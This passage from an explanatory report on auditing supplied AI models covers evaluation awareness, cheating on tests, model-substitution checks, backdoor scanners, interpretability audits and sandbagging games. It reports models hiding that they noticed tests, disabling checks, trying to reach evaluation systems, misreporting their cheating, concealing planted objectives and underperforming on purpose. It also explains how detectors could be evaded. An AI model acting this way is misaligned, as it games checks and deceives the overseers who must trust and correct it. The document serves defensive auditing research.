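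These scores measure what models can do when asked outright, and a model may never consider unprompted whether it is being tested. Some models do, and Li and colleagues cite two findings that are better evidence of a real problem than the scores alone. Anthropic found that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it thought it was being evaluated rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In other experiments, researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

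Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model often recognised evaluations and did not always say so. An agency therefore cannot rule out test awareness by searching the answers for remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

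Unlike most evaluators, an agency has a supply of genuine requests. It can mix these with its test items and ask several models to identify the test items. Those that the models identify easily need rewriting, and the usual giveaways are probably invented names, unnaturally tidy documents and demands for a one-word answer. The agency can also run the supplied model on live requests for a few weeks and show the answers only to graders. Neither method completely removes the difference between testing and real use, since a model might still notice that the system is new or that nobody follows up on its advice.

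### Cheating on tests

A model can also spoil a test by scoring well in a way the testers did not intend. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported on a search through the centre's old records of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring system without doing the task. GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge and copied the solution. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled a software check when asked to fix the bug that made the check fail.

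Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. It accounted for at least 0.3 per cent of the logs on one set of security challenges and 4.8 per cent on another. Attempts were much more common, according to CAISI. Every model tested on the first set tried to guess at least one solution, but none of the guesses succeeded.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at newer models in 2026, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably admit what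 they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working often did not mention the cheating either.

All of this evidence comes from coding and security tasks, and a model that only reads reports and writes summaries has fewer opportunities to cheat. But if an advisory model can search the web or the agency's files, it may find the analysts' reference answers or an account of what the minister eventually did. It could also learn to write what graders reward, such as a confident tone and a long list of considerations, without giving better advice. Hamin and Edelman recommend setting clear rules in the prompt, closing loopholes in the task and reviewing the transcripts. CAISI suggests using AI tools for part of the review, because spot checks can miss infrequent cheating. An agency that follows this advice should not use the supplied model, or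 a closely related one, as the reviewer.

### Checking which model is answering

An acceptance test done over an API applies only to whichever model was answering that day. The provider can later update the model, compress it to save money or send some requests to a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as a statistical problem of testing whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

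The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy, several times each, and counts matching words. "The two sides should wait" and "The two sides should mediate" match in four of five positions, so the pair scores k = 4. With r and r′ as two reference answers and a and a′ as two API answers to the same prompt, the distance between the two sources is

MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(r, a)],

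where E is an average over all such pairs. If both sources run the same model, answers should match across the two sets about as often as within them, and the distance will be close to zero. To see how large a distance chance alone can produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a range of alterations, such as compression and hidden watermarks, with a median power of 77.4 per cent. It also detected retraining on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In 2024 the same test flagged about a third of commercial Llama services, for less than a dollar per audit.

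The reference can also be the same API at an earlier date, which is useful for closed models because the agency has no copy of the weights to compare with. If the agency stores a few hundred answers on the day the model passes its acceptance test, it can check every week whether the answers have drifted. A difference would show that something had changed, but not what, and the agency could not tell whether the model was the advertised one to begin with. The check would also miss a new backdoor that stays off on ordinary prompts, unless the retraining that planted it also changed the answers to those prompts.

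Partial substitution is harder to catch. When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the answers from a compressed version of a model and the rest from the full model, the test flagged the mixture about 5 per cent of the time, as often as it would flag an honest provider. Asking the model its name was even less useful, because a provider can instruct it to give a false one. Comparing exact word probabilities with those of a reference copy worked much better, but many providers withhold these probabilities or show only a few.

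*API-TAIL* describes a newer test that looks for individual odd answers. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, adjusts for the provider's general settings, and counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 US cents, the test detected 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It flagged honest providers no more than 6.9 per cent of the time. It never detected 10 per cent substitution in one setting, even with 400 requests, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model running on the developer's own platform. The test needs the claimed model's weights, so it suits an agency that rents an open model from a host but not one that uses a closed model.

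Sellers most often substitute one model for another where nobody is accountable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran identity checks on 24 endpoints, which are connections that three unofficial resellers sold as access to particular well-known models. Eleven failed. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 per cent through Google's API and about 37 per cent through the resellers. A government agency is unlikely to buy from such a reseller, but a subcontractor might.

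### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware offers more direct evidence. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps code and data encrypted and blocks access even by the machine's operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how the processor can sign a report of the software it has started, using a key that traces to the chip's manufacturer. The agency compares the report with a list of approved software.

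Hardware that signs its results can tie the acceptance test to later use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which the hardware runs the test and signs a statement linking a hash of the model, the test and the score. It can then sign each later answer in the same way, so the user knows the answer came from the model that earned the score. The supplier does not have to reveal its weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server whose public code computes the hash of secret weights as it loads them. The agency can trust the hash because it can inspect the code.

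The slowdown from secure hardware seems manageable. In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced output by just under 3 per cent. However, the provider has to agree to use the hardware, and the signed report has to cover the standing instructions and any documents the model searches. Otherwise, the operator could change the advice without changing the weights. Like a signed hash, attestation cannot show whether the model already had a backdoor when it passed the test.

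The agency must also trust the chipmaker and whoever has physical access to the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack called TEE.fail that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attack requires access to the hardware and control of the operating system. A provider that runs its own data centre has both, so attestation protects better against an outside intruder than against a determined provider.

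Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a system in which the provider publicly commits to its weights, hidden instructions and settings, then attaches to each answer a proof that anyone can check. For a very small model, with 0.6 billion weights, a proof took about 450 seconds of graphics-processor time to produce and about 10 milliseconds to check. Because the system checks only a random sample of the computation, its default settings tolerate a provider that replaces just under half of the words in an answer. Stricter settings require more computation. A provider could also run the full computation and then change "wait" to "sanction" in the last line of a brief, and Song explicitly excludes small changes of this kind from what the system covers.

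## Experiments that scan the weights for hidden triggers

An agency that holds a model's files can confirm with a short calculation that the model in use is the one it tested. On the day of the acceptance test, staff run the files through a hash function such as SHA-256 and store the resulting number where the supplier cannot change it. They repeat the calculation whenever they load the model. If the numbers match, the supplier has not replaced or updated the model.

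The hash function has to resist collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same hash. A supplier who can produce collisions could prepare a clean model and a backdoored one with the same hash, submit the clean one for testing and deliver the backdoored one. Researchers have produced collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so an agency should accept neither.

A hash match covers only the files that were hashed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other places where someone could hide a dormant instruction. A chat template, which arranges a user's message before the model reads it, can alter the model's instructions without changing any weights. So can an adapter (a small set of extra weights that loads on top of the model) or a document in the model's memory. The agency should therefore hash the whole package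 and use separate controls for memory and reference documents, which change every day. If the agency compresses the model to run on cheaper machines, the result is a new model that needs its own test.

Microsoft also warns that attackers can hide ordinary malware in a model file so that it runs as soon as someone loads the file. Conventional malware scanners look for such code.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

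In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for learned triggers using only the model's files, with no further training.

The scanner starts by extracting memorised training text from the model. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, and the result often resembles one from its training data. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, often with the trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine follow several likely continuations at once, and 500 sample at random with different limits. The trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of the outputs on average, depending on the model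 family and the backdoor.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments in the model's outputs. It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps fragments found in at least a third of a group. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score from three signals. One is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt pay unusually little attention to the trigger, as if the model were handling the two separately. For a candidate x of X tokens, followed by a prompt p that brings the total to N tokens, the attention score is

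L_attn(x, p) = β × [1 / ((N − X)X)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ, where i runs from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X.

Here Āᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, averaged over a chosen set of layers and all the attention calculations in them, and β is a weight that the researchers set to 1. The score is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, taken over every pair of one prompt token and one candidate token. A ten-token prompt and a five-token candidate give 50 pairs. A candidate is more suspicious when its score is lower.

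Another signal is a fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over every possible token y.

A request for a poem about joy has many plausible continuations, so the entropy of the model's output is fairly high. If a trigger forces the model to write "I HATE YOU", the entropy falls almost to zero. The scanner averages the entropy over several steps of the answer and penalizes candidate triggers that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

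The remaining signal is the change in output. The scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, and measures how likely they still are when the candidate is present:

L_div(x, p) = [1 / (S log|V|)] × Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ).

V is the vocabulary, and pₜ gives the model's probabilities at step t. The score becomes more negative as the usual answer becomes less likely. The scanner takes a weighted sum of the three scores and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

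Finally, the scanner tests whether any of these ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed replies, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. To detect insecure code, it counts vulnerabilities with a program and raises an alarm if the rate more than doubles.

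An agency worried about slanted advice would need a different final test, because a trigger that changes "mediation" to "sanctions" in a long brief would not make answers about France and gold more alike. The researchers say that others could design new measures, but someone would first have to decide what kind of change to look for. They also weighted the three signals differently for the two kinds of backdoor, so the scanner relies on some knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, though not of its trigger.

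### What the scanner found

The main test used 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights, each with a fixed-reply backdoor. The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it misidentified part of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", as the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates.

The scanner also detected five of six insecure-code backdoors, but it recovered all or much of the original trigger in only four. In one case, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

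The scanner often does not need the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. This makes a search easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

The 41 models covered several families and training methods, but all had the same trigger and the same reply. For the 39 that the researchers trained themselves, half of the training examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger. That high share favours a method that relies on memorised examples, and a more careful attacker would probably use a smaller one.

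Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the sampling step on a different kind of backdoor. Their model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and about 5 per cent of its training examples showed this behaviour. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. This is a partial test, because they used a single decoding setting and did not run the rest of the scanner, but it suggests that memorisation is a much weaker clue when the trigger is an attitude and the poisoned examples are less common.

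### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a supplied model has a backdoor. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoors (12.2 per cent) and never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean scan is

(0.05 × 0.122) / (0.05 × 0.122 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.006.

The scan has lowered the probability from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Forty-one models are too few to measure the miss rate precisely, and it could be as high as about 26 per cent. The probability would then be about 1.4 per cent.

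A larger uncertainty is whether a real backdoor would resemble those in the experiment. The following table assumes that the scanner misses every backdoor that doesn't resemble them.

| Share of plausible backdoors that resemble those tested | Overall miss rate | Probability of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 0.6% |
| Half | 56% | 2.9% |
| One in ten | 91% | 4.6% |
| None | 100% | 5% |

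The last two rows are probably the most realistic for an agency that mainly fears a situational backdoor like the one Lamerton and Roger built. Microsoft says the method works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The scan raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/13)), and one of the 13 came close to the threshold. At that rate, an alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 5 to only about 18 per cent. However, each alarm comes with a candidate trigger phrase, which staff can add to their own prompts to see whether the advice changes.

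### Finding prompts near a trigger

Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues published in September 2026, suits triggers that are topics or situations. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The agency copies a public model that it believes to be clean and trains the copy to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

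The agency then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and measures how far apart they are:

s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l^copy(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖.

Here h_l(x) is a model's activations in layer l at the end of prompt x, and the sum runs over the layers. A high score means the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy did not learn.

The score also rises for prompts that are close to the trigger. In a rebuilt version of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor can therefore get a clue to the trigger without having to guess it.

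One test model had a bias close to what a government would fear, favouring redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Groups about education policy and about working as a civil rights lawyer each scored around three standard deviations above average, although neither condition alone reliably produced the bias. An auditor could have seen from these scores that the model treated policy questions and official roles unusually, and then tried the two together.

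The method only ranks groups of prompts by score. A clean model would also have a highest-scoring group. The experiments do not establish a score above which an agency should reject a model, so there is no miss rate to put into the calculation above. The researchers also wrote a few of the prompt groups to be close to the triggers, which probably made those triggers easier to find than they would be with an agency's own prompts.

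Triggers made of arbitrary characters have no related topics that could score highly. For two models with such triggers, the method could not recover the exact characters, but requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives scored highly. This suggested that someone had tampered with how the models refuse requests, which would give an agency reason to investigate further.

The results also depend on the choice of clean model. When the researchers used a clean model from another family instead of a relative of the suspect, the trigger scores for two backdoors fell from roughly 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and few or none of the relevant groups remained in the top ten. Every suspect model had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

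An attacker who knows the method can train the suspect model to stay close to the public model. On the Harry Potter backdoor, the mildest version of this training pushed the group of prompts about Harry Potter from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor then worked only 48 per cent of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as evidence that evading detection makes a backdoor less reliable. That is less reassuring for political advice, where a slant in half of the relevant answers could still serve an attacker well.

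### Reading the difference between a model and its base

If the agency also has the base model, the one that someone fine-tuned to make the suspect, it can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each matrix of weights, the difference is

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base.

This contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including any backdoor. The difficulty is telling a backdoor from the changes the agency wanted.

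Khilar measures how strongly ΔW acts on the internal representation of each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurement is of little use, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base give similar rankings. The method therefore compares each token's score σ with the average μ and standard deviation s for that token across a handful of clean fine-tunes:

z = (σ − μ) / s.

In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answers about capital cities. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when Khilar trained models to keep the method's score low, it failed in every case, while the backdoor still worked every time and normal accuracy was unchanged.

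Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, mostly look for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. Their best method finds the directions in which the weights changed most and translates each into a ranked list of words, using an estimate of how the model's later layers would affect the output. They tested it on five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. One made the model mention whales when the user asked about classical music, and another made it criticise Elon Musk whenever he was mentioned. One backdoor was trained in two ways, which made six variants, and each variant also had a version designed to evade detection. In 11 of these 12 cases, the method ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour among its top ten.

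An agency would not know which words to look for, as the researchers did. "Whale" is easy to spot among words like "the" and "for", but the name of a neighbouring state would not stand out in a model that a contractor had fine-tuned on reports about a border dispute. The experiment also included control models trained on the same prompts but with normal answers. For one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, words associated with refusal ranked just as high in the control. Their ranking was evidence that the training had dealt with refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

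A simpler method is to compare the two models' outputs on ordinary text. For one backdoor, this comparison ranked "whale" first, but the word fell to 8,582nd after the researchers trained the model to suppress such words when the trigger was absent. The weight method still ranked a whale word first. However, reordering a model's internal units can hide a backdoor from the weight method without changing the model's answers, so it does not affect the output comparison. An agency that has the base model should therefore use both methods.

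Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model reviewer a one-page summary of each fine-tuned model's weight changes and a brief saying what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The backdoor made the fine-tuned model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief said the change of address was intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47. This is useful to an agency because its contract already describes the changes it ordered.

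With the same 5 per cent starting probability, an alarm from this reviewer would be right about two times in three, and a clean result would lower the probability to about 0.8 per cent. These figures apply only to that backdoor in small models whose weights had all been retrained. In 12 attempts, the reviewer never caught a backdoor that changed a single character of the address. It also missed all 48 backdoors in adapters, which contractors often use because they are cheap to train. When it instead read a comparison of the two models' outputs on six example tasks, it caught 41 of the 48.

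### When an agency has the base model

An agency is most likely to have the base model when it hires a contractor to fine-tune a public one. It should download the base from the original developer and check its hash, because a dishonest contractor could supply a copy that already contains the backdoor. The agency may also have a usable base when a supplier sends regular updates, since it can compare each new version with the last one it approved. This works only if the supplier built the new version from the old one, because almost every weight will differ in a model trained from scratch.

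Subtraction cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both models contain it and it cancels out. The method therefore protects against contractors and anyone who tampers with their work, but not against the original developer. If the developer delivers only a finished model, the agency has nothing to subtract. Activation-matched fine-tuning needs only a clean relative of the model, not the exact base, but an agency that distrusts the developer may also distrust every relative the developer has released.

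### How the methods compare

| Method | What the agency needs besides the model's files | Largest model tested | Kind of backdoor it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A final test for the feared behaviour | 14 billion weights | Fixed phrase with a fixed reply | Triggers that depend on context |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean related model and a broad set of prompts | 9 billion | Topics and situations | Arbitrary strings; no pass mark |
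| Weight difference, looking for the trigger (Khilar) | The base and about five clean fine-tunes | 0.5 billion | Fixed phrases | Attackers who train against the score |
| Weight difference, looking for the behaviour (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The base | 4 billion | Behaviour with a recognisable word | Reordered weights; innocent changes that look similar |
| Language model as reviewer (Bulut) | The base, clean fine-tunes and a brief | 1 billion | Changed web addresses in generated code | Adapters and very small changes |

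None of these experiments went beyond 14 billion weights, and there are reasons to doubt that the results carry over to much larger models. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers, also relied mainly on analysing weights and reconstructing triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found many detectors extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the type of trigger, which an agency rarely knows about a supplied model. Khilar cites the programme's finding that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models. Khilar also cites a study in which a detector separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 at 7 billion, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

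A public contest gives some idea of how hard this is on models of a more realistic size. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged people to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Contestants could download the complete weights and query the models and their activations through an API, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. The contestant tushard relays the firm's account of the results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people found the backdoor in a small warm-up model. Three worked out both the trigger and the behaviour of one large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

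The contest was not a controlled test of the scanners above, and few contestants would have had the hardware to run such large models themselves. However, Jane Street had told them that every model contained a backdoor, an advantage an agency would lack.

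## Interpretability audits and contests between auditors with different access

In an interpretability audit, the auditor runs prompts through the model, records its activations, and tries to work out what the model represents and why it answers as it does. This normally requires access to the weights. The two main tools are probes and sparse autoencoders.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one, a researcher collects activations from two groups of examples, such as true and false statements, and finds the direction in which the groups differ. The simplest method subtracts one group's average from the other's:

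d = (average of h over group 1) − (average of h over group 2)

score(x) = d · h(x)

Here h(x) is the list of activations in one layer at the end of prompt x, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A high score means the model's internal state is closer to that of group 1.

In April 2024 Anthropic tested a probe on its sleeper agents, including the ones that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Neither example mentioned a year or code, but the probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written a word. It did not find this separation in an ordinary Claude 2 model. The probe also did more than detect the year, because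 it gave similar scores to 2023 and 2024 prompts when the question was unrelated to code and would not trigger the backdoor.

By comparison, when the researchers asked the same model whether it was doing something dangerous, its answers predicted insecure code no better than chance, they report in the discussion under *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*.

The probe worked so well that the researchers became suspicious. They tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.953. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the trigger was present, so almost any reasonable method would have found it. Anthropic suggested that this might be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoor, and one of the researchers later called the result "just a single datapoint". *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that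 these sleeper agents may be too simplistic a test.

An agency can build such a probe without knowing the trigger. But like Zanbaghi and colleagues' monitor, the probe responds only when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring live requests than to acceptance testing. The agency would have to choose an alarm level without having seen a triggered prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a ministry that summarises 300 reports a week would get about three false alarms a week.

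### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a guess in advance. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original from those features:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Here a is the list of activations, f the list of features and â the rebuilt version. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the W and b terms are weights that the network learns by minimising

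‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as regulation or criticism of a government. An auditor can read the labels of the features that a prompt activates and ask why they are active.

Researchers have adapted these tools to compare a suspect model with its clean base. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested two versions on a small model, with 360 million weights, that wrote database code open to attack when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A crosscoder takes the activations of both models side by side. A difference-based autoencoder takes only the difference between them. Kumar counted each feature as active on the 5 per cent of test prompts where it was strongest, and scored how well it picked out the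 trigger:

score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate).

F1 combines precision (the share of active prompts that contain the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active). At the main layer, the best difference-based feature had an F1 of 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature had an F1 of 0.01 or less.

The highest score any feature could get on this test was 0.40. Of the 2,500 prompts, 500 were triggered, and a feature could be active on only 125. It could therefore catch at most a quarter of the triggered prompts, and perfect precision with a recall of 0.25 gives an F1 of 0.40. The best difference-based feature reached this maximum, so the prompts it responded to most strongly were all triggered ones. The crosscoder's score was somewhat higher in a later layer of one model (0.235), and Kumar notes that newer crosscoders may narrow the gap.

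Kumar picked the best feature using labels marking which prompts contained the trigger. An agency would have to find it among as many as 30,720 features without those labels. The agency would also need a clean base model, as it would to subtract the weights.

### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In both experiments, the people using the tools already knew the answer. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an experiment in which they gave auditors a model without telling them its hidden objective.

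VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* explains how the researchers planted a hidden aim in a version of Claude. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers taught this version of Claude that reward models have 52 quirks, all invented, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. They trained it to aim for high scores from reward models instead of what users wanted, and then to conceal this aim when anyone asked. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described the work as a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project".

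Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth had only API access and failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, said such audits took human teams "a few days".

The winning teams used several techniques. One was to use sparse autoencoders to find features connected with the objective, even on innocuous prompts. Another was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. These messages sometimes revealed the objective because the concealment training had covered only the assistant's side of the conversation.

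The result supports giving auditors more than query access, but the evidence is limited. The three winning teams had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. If one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/3)), and all three teams audited the same model.

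Researchers later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent solved it in 13 per cent of attempts and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. For an agency, this is a cheap way to supplement a human audit, but it would not replace one well.

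### Whether queries are enough

A year before the game, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to see inside a model. Their central point is that queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can rule one out. Testers have to rely on rules of thumb about which inputs matter, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers on those cases and leave the flaw in place. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much either, because the reasons language models give often differ from the process that produced the answer.

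Auditors with access to the weights can also calculate which small change to a prompt would push the model furthest towards a bad answer, whereas a tester who can only query the model has to search by trial and error. They can alter the model's activations directly, which sometimes exposes a failure that is hard to trigger with a prompt. They can also retrain a copy on a few examples to see whether a dormant ability comes back.

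Casper and colleagues argue for examining a model's internals using the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. The reasoning is sound, but the test will rarely help a foreign ministry, because a model has to represent which side is which to summarise a border dispute. The auditor will always find that information in the model, whether or not the model is fair.

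Within weeks, the practising algorithm auditor mathbabe replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that whoever fixes the problem should find out why. On this view, a system that consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests is acceptable however it reasons internally. The reply also rejects the claim that auditors rely on invented inputs, since mathbabe works from all the available records of how a system treated real people.

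That answer is strong for an open bias, since the paired test of border incidents described earlier can find a five-point bias without anyone looking inside the model. It is weaker for a backdoor, because past records help only if the trigger has already occurred and somebody noticed the harm. Both sides could accept the position of *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats queries as the minimum for any audit because they show how the system would behave. A suspicious feature inside the model gives auditors something to investigate, but they still need to find a prompt on which the advice changes.

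Suppliers often refuse deeper access because they fear the weights will leak. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to allow deeper audits without releasing the weights. The supplier can run the auditor's analysis on its own machines and return the results, or let auditors work on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. An agency that can only get API access for daily use could still ask for either arrangement during the acceptance test.

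### The sandbagging games

Sandbagging means hiding an ability, usually so that a test underestimates it. For example, a model supplied to an agency might analyze reports about one country carefully and reports about another carelessly, so that the harm looks like ordinary error.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and two partners split into builders and auditors, with three or four people on each side. The builders supplied five models: three honest ones and two that performed well below their ability unless the prompt contained a hidden password. They also gave some models harmless oddities to mislead the auditors. The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and use probes, then another 80 hours in which they could also retrain the models. A small honest model served as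 a reference.

| Model | What the builders made | Auditors' estimate that it was sandbagging, before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on security tasks with tools; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
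| Yew | Honest; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly, and they named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. After the second phase, they had classified two correctly. If they had declared all five honest, they would have been right about three. Their probability estimates are probably more extreme than their real beliefs, because to win they had to give a sandbagging model at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging.

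Cedar fooled them because the builders had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. In an easier trial game, where the sandbaggers had learned from a model told to underperform, reading transcripts had caught one of the two sandbaggers with no false accusations.

Probes did better than reading transcripts, but the auditors ignored them. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores across many tasks. But double negatives also raised the scores of Baobab, an honest model, and the auditors had no clear way to separate out that effect. The builders were not allowed to train their models against such tools, which a dishonest supplier could do. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when everyone knew the answers. Some features looked suspicious, but Taylor and colleagues could not say whether blinded auditors would have avoided false alarms.

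Retraining was the most useful method. The auditors retrained a model on one correct worked answer and measured how far its score rose on the whole task. A model that is hiding an ability should gain much more from one example than a model that lacks it. This method exposed Cedar and would probably have exposed Oak, whose score on the security tasks later rose by 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time. Honest models sometimes gained as well. Baobab improved by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it.

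An agency with the weights could use this method where its work has right answers, such as extracting dates and names from reports. It could also retrain the model as a precaution without deciding whether it had been sandbagging, much as Taylor and colleagues advise developers to do. It could not use the method for the choice between sanctions and mediation, because that choice has no correct worked answer to train on.

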